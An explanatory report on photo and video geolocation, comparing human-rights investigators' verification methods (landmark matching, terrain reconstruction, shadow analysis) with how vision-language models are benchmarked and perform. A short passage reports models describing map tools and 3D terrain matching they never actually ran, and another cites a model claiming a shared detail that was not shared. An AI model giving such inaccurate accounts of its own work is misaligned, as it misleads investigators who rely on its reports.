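# Human-rights photo verification as the expert benchmark for AI image geolocation

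## Finding a location, proving it, and what a human baseline is for

Geolocation means working out where a camera was from what its photo or video shows. Journalists and human-rights researchers do it by comparing the buildings, roads and terrain in a picture with satellite maps and street-level imagery. Large vision-language models (LVLMs), AI models that take images and text and answer in text, now attempt the same task from a single photo and reply with a country, a town or a pair of coordinates. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic wrote in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* that the best of these models were "approaching superhuman capabilities", using players of an online game as the human comparison. Whether that is right depends largely on how the task is defined.

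An aerial photo of a burial site in Iran spread on social media with the claim that the graves were for girls killed by a missile. People asked chatbots whether it was real. According to The Guardian's *Risks of AI's Confidently Wrong Facts*, Google's Gemini replied that the photo showed a mass burial after the 2023 earthquake in Kahramanmaraş, Turkey, more than 2,000 km away. Grok, the assistant on X, placed it in a Jakarta cemetery during the Covid pandemic. Researchers confirmed that the site is in Iran by comparing the photo with satellite images, and dozens of other pictures show the same ground from slightly different positions.

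Geolocating such a picture involves search and verification. Search produces candidates for where the picture might have been taken. Kahramanmaraş was a plausible candidate, since graves in rows look much alike from the air. Verification means showing that the picture was taken in one place and nowhere else. Somebody compares the photo with independent imagery of the candidate, checks that the features agree, and leaves evidence that others can check.

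*From London to Java* describes how Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found and then proved the location of a viral street video. Full Fact tried ChatGPT and other models, but the clip contained too little information for them to return matching coordinates. Once the search had reached Temboro, a town on Java, the fact-checkers looked for a wall with an entrance set at an angle, a line of trees, a tiled building with green lintels, and a fairly straight street. They found a street that fitted on satellite imagery, then matched it to the video using Google Street View.

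Investigators use "verified" more strictly than most people do. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit that documents abuses in Ukraine and Afghanistan, reserves it in its *Methodology* for material whose location and date its investigators have confirmed with a high degree of confidence. Murray, McDermott and Koenig (2022), in *Mapping the Use of Open Source Research in UN Human Rights Investigations*, include checks on the file's metadata, its source and how it reached the internet as part of verification. They also describe "lead evidence", which helps investigators decide where to look next but doesn't prove anything at issue in a case. A model's guess at a location is a lead in this sense, and a good one can save investigators days.

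Most published tests of models measure only whether the model can find a location, not whether it can prove it. Epoch AI's *GeoBench* is typical. The model sees a photo, gives coordinates and a country, and is scored on its distance from the true location and on whether the country is right. A lucky guess scores the same as an equally accurate answer supported by six matching rooftops. A few benchmarks test more than this. *Where on Earth?* (2025), for example, also scores the visual clues a model relies on.

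### Who needs the exact spot

Both professionals and volunteers verify photos and videos. Eliot Higgins took up geolocation in 2011 because rival claims about which Libyan towns had fallen were impossible to judge from reports alone, as Higgins recounts in *Building expertise through UGC verification* (UGC is user-generated content). Higgins later founded Bellingcat, an investigative group that works from publicly available material. Amnesty International trains students to check whether footage is authentic and where and when it was recorded, with more than 100 volunteers active at any one time, according to *The Digital Verification Corps* (2019). Newsrooms have their own teams, such as BBC Verify. Geoconfirmed's volunteers have geolocated footage from Ukraine since the first day of the full-scale invasion. They and Bellingcat contribute to a CIR database that holds more than 20,000 videos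 and photos, over half of them verified, according to *Eyes on Russia*. UN inquiries also verify footage. For example, the commission on the protests in the Occupied Palestinian Territory reviewed and verified social-media videos before reaching its findings.

Most of these people rarely need to work out which country a photo is from. When Bellingcat tested the chatbots Bing and Bard in 2023, it gave them the city and date along with each photo, explaining that investigators often know the general area beforehand and are trying to find the precise spot. The test is described in an article carried by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). If investigators already know that a photo was taken in Kharkiv, a model that answers "Kharkiv" doesn't help them.

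The precise spot matters because the allegation usually concerns one building or one stretch of road. Amnesty looks for unlawful attacks on civilians and destruction of civilian property, and a difference of tens of metres can determine whether a missile hit a school or the compound next door. Investigators also confirm place and time to show that an event did *not* happen as claimed, a use that Exposing the Invisible's *Geolocation Methods* treats as equally central. *GroundTruth* (Venkatagiri, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues, 2019) reports that the work takes hours to days per image, with no guarantee of an answer.

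### How a model gets from a picture to coordinates

An LVLM converts the image into a long series of numbers, processes them together with the words of the request, and writes its answer, including any coordinates, piece by piece as text. Without tools, it relies on associations it learned in training between places and how they look. In *REVERSE*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) built up such associations deliberately by training a small model on four million geotagged photos to give coordinates directly from the image. With tools, the model works in a loop. In *GeoVista*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), it writes a thought, chooses an action (enlarging part of the photo or searching the web), reads the result, and repeats until it answers or runs out of turns. The *REVERSE* model can also run a reverse image search on a cropped region, and *Thinking with Map* (2026) supplies street and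 satellite maps. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities* (2025) found that tools reduced distance error by up to 30.6%. But tools can also cause errors when a model crops the wrong part of the picture, gets misleading results and follows them.

The loop resembles an investigator's routine, but it can finish without verifying anything. In *GeoAgent* (2026), models moved around inside street-level scenes before guessing. When the final guess was wrong, the extra looking had hardly brought them nearer to the true location, which the study attributes to confirmation bias. A model's own account of its method does not establish what it did, either. Chinese fact-checkers at The Paper (澎湃新闻) tested six models and tools for *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026) and found that some models' accounts mentioned map tools they could not fully access. ChatGPT later wrote that it had never run the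 three-dimensional terrain matching in Google Earth.

### What the scores count

GeoGuessr is an online game in which players start somewhere in Google Street View and mark on a map where they think they are. Closer guesses earn more points, up to 5,000 a round, and the best players compete in a world championship.

The game matters here partly because model tests have borrowed its scoring. GeoGuessr does not publish the rule, but Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, use the version that researchers and players have reconstructed:

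$$S(d) = 5000 \, e^{-10d/D}$$

Here *d* is the distance in kilometres between the guess and the true location, and *D* is about 14,917 km for the world map. A miss of 500 metres earns 4,998 points, one of 5 km earns 4,983, and one of 200 km still earns about 4,373.

So the formula is nearly insensitive to **spatial precision**, meaning how small an area an answer specifies, at the scale where investigators work. "Poland", "Kraków" and "the east gate of this car park, within 50 metres" can all be true of one photo, but only the last would let someone check which building stood behind the photographer. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026), Bellingcat's latest test of models, added a logarithmic score for this reason. On it, cutting an error from 5 km to 500 metres counts as much as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km.

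Many studies report the median distance error, the distance within which half of the guesses fall. The median is easy to read, but it doesn't show how far off the other half are. ChatGPT's median error in The Paper's test was only 0.39 km, yet three of its ten guesses were more than 25 km out.

Distance measures also assume there is an answer to measure. Investigators often decline to give one, so three more terms are needed. **Coverage** is the share of attempted images for which somebody asserts a location. An analyst who tries twenty photos and publishes places for eight has a coverage of 40%. **Reliability** is the share of those assertions that are right. If seven of the eight hold up, reliability is 88%, and the twelve unplaced photos do not lower it. (The threshold for "right", such as 50 metres or 25 km, has to be set first to suit the purpose.) **Abstention** is declining to assert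 a location because the evidence is too weak. One of Mistral's models did this on one of Bellingcat's 52 photos, answering that the image held insufficient information. Gemini 4 Argon also returned nothing for one photo, but this was not abstention because it kept timing out rather than judging the evidence too weak.

Game scoring treats abstention as a blunder. The instructions in *GeoGuesser Bench* allow "I do not know", but that answer scores zero and any guess at all scores more, so a model that wants points should always guess. The effect on the rankings is large. On 80 locations that the researchers chose themselves, GPT-5.4 answered every time and averaged 4,221 points. GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243. Yet on the locations it did answer, GPT-5.2 averaged 4,324, slightly better than GPT-5.4; since all its zeros were abstentions, the two averages imply that it answered only 23 of the 80. Mao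 and colleagues warn against reading much into the higher figure, because a model that picks its moments may be picking the easy ones. Still, a gap of three thousand points here is mostly a gap in coverage, and the headline score presents it as a gap in skill. (Neither model was anywhere near verification. An average of 4,324 points is equivalent to a miss of roughly 217 km.)

Test designers can also avoid the issue by filtering photos beforehand. Wang and colleagues removed those with almost no clues to their location, such as close-ups of food, indoor rooms and plain landscapes. This is sensible for comparing models on solvable problems, but investigators receive unfiltered photos, and part of their job is recognising when a photo cannot be located.

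### Three meanings of "expert benchmark"

Calling human experts the benchmark for a model can mean quite different things, and arguments about "superhuman" geolocation tend to slide between them.

A human baseline is most commonly a score for the model to beat. Experts attempt the task, and evaluators compare their scores with the model's. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, sets its baseline carefully. At least two specialists attempt each task with the same computing budget and time limit as the models, and the best human attempt becomes the expert baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state at least how many people took part and what qualified them, since readers cannot interpret a comparison with "experts" without knowing which kind. This matters in geolocation because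 a champion GeoGuessr player and a UN investigator are both experts, but there is no strong reason to expect either to do well at the other's work under the other's rules.

Experts can also supply a procedure. CIR's analysts archive the original file, match its visible features against satellite or street-level imagery, and compare the result with other sources, then a senior investigator reviews their work. The Berkeley Protocol sets minimum standards for such work across the field. If the procedure is the benchmark, a model fails when it names the right street without checkable evidence, but may well pass when it works through the steps and reports that the location cannot be established. Higgins made a related point in April 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025), comparing the new models to an electric whisk, which speeds up the job but still leaves the cook to check the result.

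The remaining meaning is a source of trusted answers. Any test needs ground truth, which here is the real location, known independently of whoever is taking the test. The phone's GPS record provides it for holiday photos but often not for footage of a bombing, because most social platforms strip that data on upload. The location that investigators have established may then be the best truth available. Experts can also provide the answer key for reasons. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) collected 800 written explanations from three top GeoGuessr players and scored models on how closely their stated evidence agreed with the players'. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored about 44 out of 100, while a language model that knew the location but never saw the image scored 18. The players averaged only about 57 when compared with one another. Two experts can both be right about a place but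 point to different bollards, so an answer key for reasons is much less exact than one for coordinates.

These roles conflict when the same people fill more than one of them in a test. If investigators' published locations are the ground truth, the investigators score perfectly by construction, and a model loses points for a correct answer wherever they made a mistake. Using the investigators as a human baseline requires photos whose true locations someone else knows.

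GeoGuessr players became the usual human comparison partly because the game produces many scores, but its task ends once the player guesses a location. Open-source investigators follow a procedure designed for verification rather than scoring. The questions are whether their practice should be the expert standard for judging LVLMs, in which of these roles, and what a fair comparison would have to hold equal between a person and a model, including the photos, the tools and the option to decline to answer.

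## Matching landmarks and terrain to satellite imagery

The central step in the investigators' procedure is landmark matching, in which they pair features in a photo with the same features in satellite, map or street-level imagery. Many of the places they work on have no street-level imagery, so they often have to match an eye-level photo to an overhead view.

According to Venkatagiri and colleagues, an investigator usually starts by looking at who posted the image and what they claimed about it, then searches the picture for road signs, business names, phone numbers and unusual buildings or landforms. In their example, somebody posts a photo of a violent protest, supposedly in Germany. The signs and architecture look Austrian, and a reverse image search on an unfamiliar logo leads to a business with offices in three Austrian cities, which narrows the search from a whole country to those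 three cities.

The next step is to redraw the scene as it would look from above. A row of shopfronts becomes a line of roofs along a road, and anything painted on a wall disappears. Many of a photo's most striking details are therefore useless, and choosing ones that can be seen from above takes practice. In Bellingcat's *Geolocation of Infrastructure Destruction in Cameroon* (2018), the only initial location clue was that the video came from the city of Kumbo. The investigator picked out a long red roof beside a road, with shops and an unfinished building on the other side, because those would show up on satellite imagery.

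The investigator then scans imagery of the candidate area for that arrangement, which takes four hours in the Austrian illustration. Map databases can shorten the search. *SPOT* (Khellaf, Schlicht and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that turns a written description of a scene into a search of OpenStreetMap, a free map maintained by volunteers. According to DW Innovation's *Geolocation verification with AI tools, what's our solution?*, a request for a parking space within 200 metres of a communication tower and a power tower in Legnago, Italy, returned a single result, which was correct. But the tool finds only objects that volunteers have mapped and labelled as the searcher expects, so a park labelled as a public square won't appear in a search for parks. On 195 real queries from journalists and fact-checkers, the language model that interprets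 requests got the search area right 92% of the time, but the spatial relations between objects only 48% of the time.

Once investigators find a candidate location, they compare its satellite image with the photo feature by feature, checking that the same features appear in the same order and with the same spacing. They also check for features that should be visible in the photo but aren't. If the satellite image shows a water tower where the photo shows open sky, they reject the location unless the tower was built after the photo was taken.

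Objects that line up in a photo can be used to find the camera's position. Suppose a lamp post stands exactly in front of the left corner of a school. On the satellite image, the camera must lie on the line drawn from the corner through the post and extended towards the photographer. Another pair of aligned objects gives a second line, and the camera was where the two lines cross. This works best when one object is close to the camera and the other is far behind it. If the post is 20 metres from the camera and the school corner is 100 metres behind the post, a 2-metre error in plotting the corner moves the line at the camera by 0.4 metres, while the same error in plotting the post moves it by 2.4 metres. With two peaks 5 and 6 km away, a 10-metre error in plotting either one moves the line at the camera by 50 or 60 metres.

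### How many features are enough

An invented example gives a sense of how easily places match by coincidence. Suppose a photo shows a road junction in a city with 10,000 junctions, and each feature the investigator picks out (a canal on one side, say, or a domed roof on the corner) fits one junction in ten by chance. If the features are independent, the expected number of wrong junctions that fit all *k* of them is about

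$$N = 10{,}000 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^{k}$$

Matching on three features leaves about 10 chance matches on average, four leaves one, and five leaves 0.1. An investigator who stops at three features and accepts the first junction that fits has roughly a one in eleven chance of being right.

Five features are much better, but they are not conclusive if the region is in doubt. If the photo came from another city, there is still nearly a 10% chance that at least one junction here fits all five. Someone who searches ten wrong cities of this size should expect to find about one convincing match.

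Correlated features narrow the search less than this arithmetic suggests. A canopy, a paved forecourt and a small shop are all parts of a filling station, so a junction with the canopy will nearly always have the other two. If the forecourt and the shop each accompany the canopy nine times in ten, five features that include these three leave about 8 chance matches instead of 0.1. Identical apartment blocks from one developer cause the same problem.

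Excusing mismatches also makes false matches more likely. When six independent features must all fit, the expected number of chance matches is 0.01. If the investigator will overlook a mismatch in any one of them, perhaps because a building might have been new or the satellite image old, that number rises to 0.55. The excuse is sometimes correct, but it needs separate evidence, such as a dated image that shows the building under construction.

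### Matching a ridge line

In open country the skyline can do the work of buildings. A digital elevation model is a grid of ground heights, and with one of these, software can compute the skyline visible from any candidate position. In each compass direction *φ* it finds the steepest upward angle to any point on the ground:

$$\theta(\phi) = \max_{r}\ \arctan\frac{z(r,\phi) - z_0}{r}$$

Here *z(r, φ)* is the height of the ground at distance *r* in that direction, and *z₀* is the height of the camera. The formula leaves out the Earth's curvature, which matters little for hills a few kilometres away. Plotting the angle against the direction gives an outline to compare with the ridge in the photo. Investigators often do this by eye, tilting the view in Google Earth until they are looking along the ground.

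Errors in the height data hardly affect distant ridges. An error of 5.6 metres changes the angle to a ridge 5 km away by about 0.06 degrees, too little to notice in a phone video, while it changes the angle to a bank 50 metres away by more than 6 degrees. However, a distant ridge looks almost the same from anywhere in the neighbourhood. Investigators can therefore use a good ridge match to identify a hillside with some confidence, but they need nearer features to find the spot on it.

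BBC Africa Eye's *Cameroon atrocity*, better known as *Anatomy of a Killing*, depended on such a match. The investigators were tracing a video that began to circulate in July 2018, in which soldiers lead away two women and two young children, blindfold them and shoot them. The Cameroonian government initially called it fake news. Many social media users placed the scene in north-west Cameroon and some in Mali, as Poynter, a US journalism institute, reported. The first 40 seconds show a mountain range with a distinctive profile. The team searched Google Earth, and then a Cameroonian source suggested looking near Zelevet, a town in the far north close to the Nigerian border. There they found "an exact match for that ridge line", in the words of BBC posts quoted by El Plural, a Spanish news site. The ridge put the scene on a dirt road outside the town, and the team then matched trees, roads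 and buildings from slowed-down footage to satellite imagery. (*How to get started with open-source investigations* places it just outside the village of Krawa Mafa instead, which may simply be a closer reference point.)

A terrain match is usually stronger evidence when someone named the place in advance than when an analyst found it by scanning imagery, because a ridge compared with thousands of hillsides will resemble some of them by chance. The advantage was smaller in this case. According to CJR's *A master class in how to verify a video using digital tools* (2018), the source suggested the area because the ridge looked familiar, so the tip and the ridge match rest on the same evidence. The trees, roads and buildings were a more independent check.

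Satellite images from different dates also helped show when the killings happened. One building in the video has walls that did not exist in November 2014, and another building in the area was later demolished. Together with the soldiers' shadows, these details narrowed the date to between 20 March and 5 April 2015.

### Mahibere Dego

Amnesty International's *How to Crack Complex Geolocation Challenges* describes a harder terrain match. In early March 2021, five videos appeared online of soldiers detaining and then executing unarmed men, purportedly in Tigray, the region of northern Ethiopia where war had begun the previous November. Four of the videos show one location and the fifth shows another. Amnesty worked with CNN to find both locations. It suspected that anything it published would be dismissed as fake, and the Ethiopian military later called the videos a fabrication.

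The footage showed the soldiers and prisoners at the edge of an escarpment. The team narrowed the search to an area south-east of Mahibere Dego, a small town 15 km from Axum, and used shadows to exclude much of the surrounding plateau. It then studied every nearby escarpment with similar general features and settled on a likely spot. Google Earth showed a gully there that resembled one in the videos.

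But the mountains in the background did not quite match those in Google Earth. The program drapes a sharp satellite photo over a much coarser model of the ground, so a cliff edge that is clear in the photo can be almost flat in the model. Amnesty estimated that the model for this area lost any relief finer than about 65 to 85 metres. The default viewpoint was also a problem because it sits 2 to 10 metres above the ground, higher than a person holds a phone.

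The team therefore exported the terrain into Blender, a 3D modelling program, and laid a recent high-resolution satellite image over it. They tracked the footage to reproduce the camera's movement and estimate its focal length, then positioned this virtual camera using the frame that showed the gully most clearly. They marked a curved path on the mountainside, a dense patch of greenery on the hilltop and the profile of the mountain behind, and projected the marks from the camera onto the terrain. The features generally matched, but the gully's outline from the video did not line up exactly with the gully in the model.

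Either the camera was in the wrong place or the terrain data was wrong. To find out which, the team placed model bushes on small dark patches in the satellite image that were probably bushes. The model bushes lined up with the ones in the footage. With the foreground fixed this way, the ground in the model appeared to be about 2 metres off. Amnesty had allowed for 5.6 metres, a published error figure for elevation data in Africa, so bad terrain data was enough to explain the mismatch. A cliffside later in the footage then matched too.

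The 2-metre figure is weaker support than it looks because it comes from the reconstruction it is supposed to check. The bushes and the cliffside seem more persuasive, since the satellite image determined where the bushes had to go and the team matched the cliff only after settling the foreground.

The fifth video was harder to locate because it showed a mountain outline but no distinctive foreground. The reconstruction established only that the person filming stood at least 20 to 25 metres from the cliff edge. Amnesty found a spot at the end of a path that fitted this distance, tested how far the camera could move before the view no longer matched, and reported the location with lower confidence.

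A separate team from the BBC, Bellingcat and the news outlet Newsy had worked on the same footage with PeakVisor, a program that draws mountain outlines from different elevation data. The team's estimate was about 250 metres from Amnesty's. In Amnesty's model, the slope at the other team's spot looks too steep for the scene. However, the satellite image suggests a cliff there, so the elevation data could be off by more than 5.6 metres, and Amnesty could not rule the spot out. Amnesty argues that the case needed only the general location, which both investigations could report. Still, Amnesty gave its likely spot as coordinates with six decimal places, which specify a point to about ten centimetres and don't reflect the actual precision of the estimate.

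### What limits the precision

In a town with sharp, recent imagery, landmark matching can probably place a camera to within a few metres. The clearest evidence that the pictures contain enough information is a software system described in *Beyond Local Refinement* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which finds a camera's position within a satellite image 400 metres across. Its median error was about 2 metres, but its mean error was 12 metres in cities it had trained on and 20 metres in cities it had not. Most answers were nearly exact, while a few were far off because the system chose a similar-looking place.

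An investigator can match a photo to the right place and still get inaccurate coordinates. If the provider has positioned the whole satellite image a few metres off, the camera's coordinates will be wrong by the same amount. The camera's position relative to the building behind it will still be right, and the allegation often depends on that relative position. Tall buildings also appear to lean in images taken at an angle. From a satellite 20 degrees off vertical, the roof of a 30-metre building appears about 11 metres from its base, so investigators need to use the base when drawing a line of sight. In mountains, the elevation data usually limits accuracy, and uncertainty can run to hundreds of metres, as at Mahibere Dego.

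### Old, altered and missing imagery

The reference imagery may be out of date or not exist. When journalists verified footage of police violence at Nigeria's 2024 protests, Google's maps lacked current, detailed data even for Abuja, the capital. According to GIJN's *Rewriting the Rules of Digital Verification*, the journalists used residents' drive-through videos in place of Street View and drone footage from YouTube in place of satellite images. The protest footage was often poor, with smoke, vehicles and crowds hiding the buildings. The team linked clips of the same event so they could use a landmark visible in one to locate another. Local people can sometimes recognise a hand-painted shop sign that isn't on any map.

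Destruction creates a similar gap. If shelling has flattened a street, satellite images taken before the attack won't match video filmed afterward, and vice versa. The investigator needs images taken shortly before and shortly after the attack, or has to rely on features that survive, such as the road layout and the shape of the land.

Imagery can also be false. Strick (2026), in *Satellite Imagery, manipulation and account transparency*, shows a Russian military site near St Petersburg that was hidden on Yandex Maps under repeated squares of trees. Other providers' images showed the buildings. In another case, an aerial photo bought from a supplier had trees, fields and invented roads in place of a weapons storage area at Volkel, a Dutch air base. An investigator who trusted either image could reject the correct location because the buildings seemed to be missing. False imagery could also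 lead an investigator to accept the wrong location. In March 2026 the Tehran Times published before-and-after images of a supposed American radar in Qatar, but Deutsche Welle found that the place was a naval base in Bahrain and that AI had generated the "after" image. Comparing several providers' images catches crude edits. Strick warns that less repetitive edits, including those made with AI, could be harder to spot from the image alone.

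### How well models do the same step

Models are good at telling very different places apart. *GeoX-Bench* (Zheng, Ying and colleagues, 2025) gave models a ground photo and four satellite images, one of which showed the right place. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 86% of the time and OpenAI's o3 84%, compared with 25% for guessing. They did much worse at finding the camera's position and direction, both of which are needed to work out lines of sight. Both models located the photographer in the satellite image 19% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing, and o3 was right half the time about which of four compass directions the camera faced.

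A high score on such a test can also be less useful than it sounds. GPT-4o was right 90% of the time when asked whether a photo was taken at the centre of a given satellite image. If it accepted one wrong place in ten, it would accept about 1,000 wrong junctions in the invented city of 10,000, which narrows the search about as much as one feature does.

The decisions that matter most to an investigator come later, between places that look alike. Hu and colleagues tested models on these decisions by having them choose between the last two candidates from the team's search system. GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly 57% of the time in areas 200 metres across and 59% in areas 400 metres across, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 67% and 73%. Neither is the strongest model its maker has released. Both improved when the researchers added a "depth ring", a plot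 of the estimated distance from the camera to the nearest surface in every direction. GPT-5.6 Terra gained 7 to 11 percentage points. This suggests that part of the difficulty is extracting the layout from the pictures, since the models could make some use of the layout when it was supplied.

Accuracy also depends on how the model is asked to judge the candidates. *Zero-shot Vision-Language Reranking for Cross-View Geolocalization* (Erzurumlu, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested two small, fairly old models on re-ranking the top twenty results from a specialised search system, which had ranked the right satellite image first for 61% of photos. When the models gave a separate yes-or-no judgement on each candidate, accuracy fell to about 15%, and asking them to reason first made it worse. When they compared candidates in pairs, one model raised accuracy to 65%, but the other reached only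 30%. Pairwise comparison also has a serious drawback for verification, because it always produces a winner, even when every candidate is wrong.

A model's written reasons for a match don't guarantee that the match is real. In *What Words Keep of a Place*, Abu Lehyeh, Jung and Wshah (2026) had a model describe street panoramas and satellite images in words, then judge from the descriptions alone which of ten neighbouring places fitted. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 20% for a simple count of shared words. Most of the useful information was in the road layout. The model gave checkable reasons for each decision, but in one false match it cited a detail as shared when only one of the two descriptions included it.

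People are better than AI models at matching ground-level photos to overhead views, although the size of the gap depends on which people are tested. *m2sv* (Shin, Buriek and Molybog, 2026) tested whether people and models could tell which of the directions marked on an overhead map a Street View camera faced at a junction. Gemini 3 Pro scored 65% and GPT-5 57%, where guessing would score 31%. Eight human annotators averaged 72%, and an expert who had helped to build the dataset scored 95%. The average leaves out two annotators whose answers agreed with nobody else's, one of whom had misunderstood the map marker and systematically chose the opposite direction. The best model was therefore close to an attentive newcomer but far behind someone with practice. People also did better in tests that combine drone and ground views. In *AirGroundBench* (2026), the strongest models averaged in the mid-50s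 and humans about 80%, and in *AeroGround* (2026), humans scored 93%, well above every model.

Map tools help models find exact spots, but mostly not by matching photos to satellite imagery. *Thinking with Map* gave a mid-sized open model a set of map tools, and the share of Chinese street photos it placed within 500 metres rose from 1% to 16%, compared with 2% for web search alone. The main source of information was a search for named places, so much of the gain probably came from reading a sign and looking up the business. Investigators do this too, but it won't help with a photo of an unmarked road. Misleading search results also cut the share of photos the model placed within 750 km from 60% to 45%, and the share recovered only after further training. The researchers never saw the model use the relative positions of objects to work out which way the camera faced, which they describe as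 a common human strategy.

Training may fix much of this weakness. Hu and colleagues built their system from a small open LVLM and trained it on hard pairs. It then chose correctly between the final two candidates about 82% of the time, well ahead of both general models. But it had advantages that investigators rarely get. Each test photo was a full 360-degree panorama with a known compass heading, and the camera was always somewhere inside the satellite image.

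## What the sun and shadows can establish

Matching landmarks shows where a camera was but seldom the time of day. Investigators work out the time from shadows, a step they call chronolocation. They use the same shadow geometry to rule out locations, as Amnesty did with much of the plateau around Mahibere Dego.

### The geometry

A vertical object of height *h* on level ground casts a shadow of length *s*. Together they give the sun's height above the horizon as an angle, *a*:

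$$\tan a = \frac{h}{s}$$

Only the ratio of an object's height to its shadow's length matters, so an investigator can measure both in pixels. The sun is 45 degrees above the horizon when the shadow is as long as the object is tall, and about 27 degrees when the shadow is twice as long.

The sun's height in turn depends on the place, the date and the time:

$$\sin a = \sin\beta\,\sin\delta + \cos\beta\,\cos\delta\,\cos\omega$$

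Here *β* is the latitude. The declination, *δ*, is the latitude where the sun passes directly overhead on that date. It moves from 23.4 degrees north in June to 23.4 degrees south in December, crossing the equator at the equinoxes. The hour angle, *ω*, is 15 degrees for every hour before or after solar noon, when the sun crosses the north-south line. The clock time of solar noon is rarely 12:00, because it depends on longitude, the time zone and summer time, and drifts by up to about 16 minutes over the year. Longitude enters the calculation only through this clock time.

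A related formula gives the sun's direction, *A*, measured from due south and positive towards the west:

$$\tan A = \frac{\sin\omega}{\sin\beta\,\cos\omega - \cos\beta\,\tan\delta}$$

The shadow points the opposite way.

A photo yields at most two measurements, the sun's height and its direction, but the formulas for the sun's position contain four unknowns: latitude, longitude, date and time of day. Other evidence has to supply at least two of these, or three if the photo gives only the length of a shadow. Shadows can't establish the year, because the sun follows nearly the same path every year, so a video recycled from the same week two years earlier will pass any shadow test.

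### Telling the time at a known place

SunCalc, a web tool that simulates the sun's path, does these calculations. The user sets the location and date and drags the sun along its path, and the tool draws the sun's direction on a map. To time a photo, an investigator marks on a satellite image where the object stands and where the tip of its shadow falls in the photo, draws a line between the two points, and drags the sun until SunCalc's line is parallel to it. The satellite image supplies north, so this works only after somebody has matched the photo to a location.

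The sun's compass direction changes by an average of 15 degrees an hour over a whole day, so misreading it by 5 degrees shifts the estimated time by about 20 minutes. But the rate varies, and in London at an equinox it is about 12 degrees an hour at sunrise and 19 at noon. The same misreading there shifts the estimate by about 26 minutes at sunrise and 16 at noon.

When a shadow's direction is unclear, its length can give the time instead. Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?* (2021) lists the conditions: a known place and date, a shadow roughly at right angles to the camera, a level surface, and a lens without heavy distortion. Its first example is a photo taken at the Al-Aqsa compound in Jerusalem on 14 October 2019. The ratio of the object's height to its shadow's length was 2.33 to 3.53, so the sun was 33.4 degrees above the horizon. With a latitude of 31.8 degrees and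 a declination of about −8.1 degrees, the formula gives an hour angle of 42 degrees, or 2 hours 48 minutes from solar noon. Solar noon that day was at about 12:25 local time, which puts the photo at 09:37, the same time SunCalc gave. The camera's clock recorded 09:43. Measuring the shadow about 4% too long could explain the six-minute difference.

The second example is a still from a video of people watching an airstrike in Zabid, Yemen, on 12 May 2015. One man's shadow was 1.74 times his height, which puts the time at 16:14. The ratio would have been 1.51 at 15:59 and 2.02 at 16:29. Bellingcat recommends reporting a window, here 15:59 to 16:29, instead of a single time.

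Shadow length was the right choice for estimating the time in Zabid. So close to the equator, the afternoon sun sinks almost straight down, and by the direction formula its compass direction changed by less than 2 degrees between 14:15 and 16:15 that day. An investigator who could read the shadow's direction to within 5 degrees could have told that it was afternoon, but little more. Near noon at higher latitudes, direction is the better guide. In London at an equinox, a shadow is only about 6% longer an hour after solar noon than at noon. Overestimating the noon shadow's length by 5% therefore shifts the estimated time by nearly an hour, and underestimating it by 5% puts the sun higher than it gets that day.

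Even perfect measurements leave two ambiguities. Every shadow length occurs once in the morning and once in the afternoon, so the investigator needs at least a rough compass direction for the shadow to choose between them. The sun also follows almost the same path on two dates each year, one on each side of the solstice (21 April and 22 August, for example).

If the date is also in doubt, shadow length alone is nearly useless. *Shadow analysis #1* (2025), from the Belgian cyber-defence laboratory Cylab, demonstrates this with a 107 cm object that cast a 140 cm shadow. The sun was at roughly the right height at 10:45 on 16 April, but the photo was taken at 13:13 on 18 March. Only the sun's direction in the photo, just west of south, ruled out the April morning.

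### Searching for a place at a known time

At any instant the sun is directly overhead at one point on Earth, and its height above the horizon drops by one degree for every 111 km from that point. Everyone who sees the sun at the same height at that instant is therefore on a circle around that point. For a height of 45 degrees, the circle's radius is 45 × 111 km, or about 5,000 km.

At noon UTC on the March equinox, a lamp post casts a shadow as long as its own height anywhere on a ring that runs through southern France, Albania, north-western Saudi Arabia, northern Somalia and north-eastern Brazil, with long stretches of ocean between them.

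Measurement error turns the ring into a band. If the shadow is 5% longer than measured, the sun's height is 43.6 degrees instead of 45, and the ring moves outward by 1.4 degrees, or about 160 km. Allowing for the same error in the other direction gives a band about 320 km wide and 28,000 km around, with an area of about 9 million square kilometres, a little less than China's. A 5% error moves the ring farthest when the sun is at 45 degrees. At 20 or 70 degrees, it moves the ring by only about 100 km, and when the sun is high the ring is also much smaller.

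At the moment used for the equinox ring, shadows in Lyon are 3% longer than the objects casting them, and shadows in Toulouse are 5% shorter. Someone who measures a photo's shadow to within 5% could not tell the two cities apart, but could rule out London, where shadows are 26% longer than their objects.

Bellingcat's *Shadow Finder* automates the calculation. HOLO's *New Bellingcat Tool Helps Investigators Geolocate Images* (2024) reported its launch that August. The user enters the date, the time, and either the object's height and shadow length or the sun's height in degrees, and the tool draws the ring on a world map. It also shades a 20% error band. If that margin applies to the shadow's length, the band is about 1,300 km wide when the sun is 45 degrees high, and in the equinox example it would include Paris but still exclude London.

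The tool requires the date and time the photo was taken, which investigators often lack. Social platforms usually strip the timestamp along with the GPS data, and people often post pictures long after taking them. An error of one hour moves the ring by 15 degrees of longitude, about 1,700 km at the equator. Bellingcat therefore also suggests trying all the feasible dates and times and discarding any candidate place that never falls on the ring.

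Shadow Finder also leaves out the sun's direction at each point of the ring. The sun's height and direction together would narrow the ring to a single spot, but investigators can't read a compass direction from a photo unless they know which way the camera faced. They usually learn that by finding the location, which is too late for the sun's direction to help the search.

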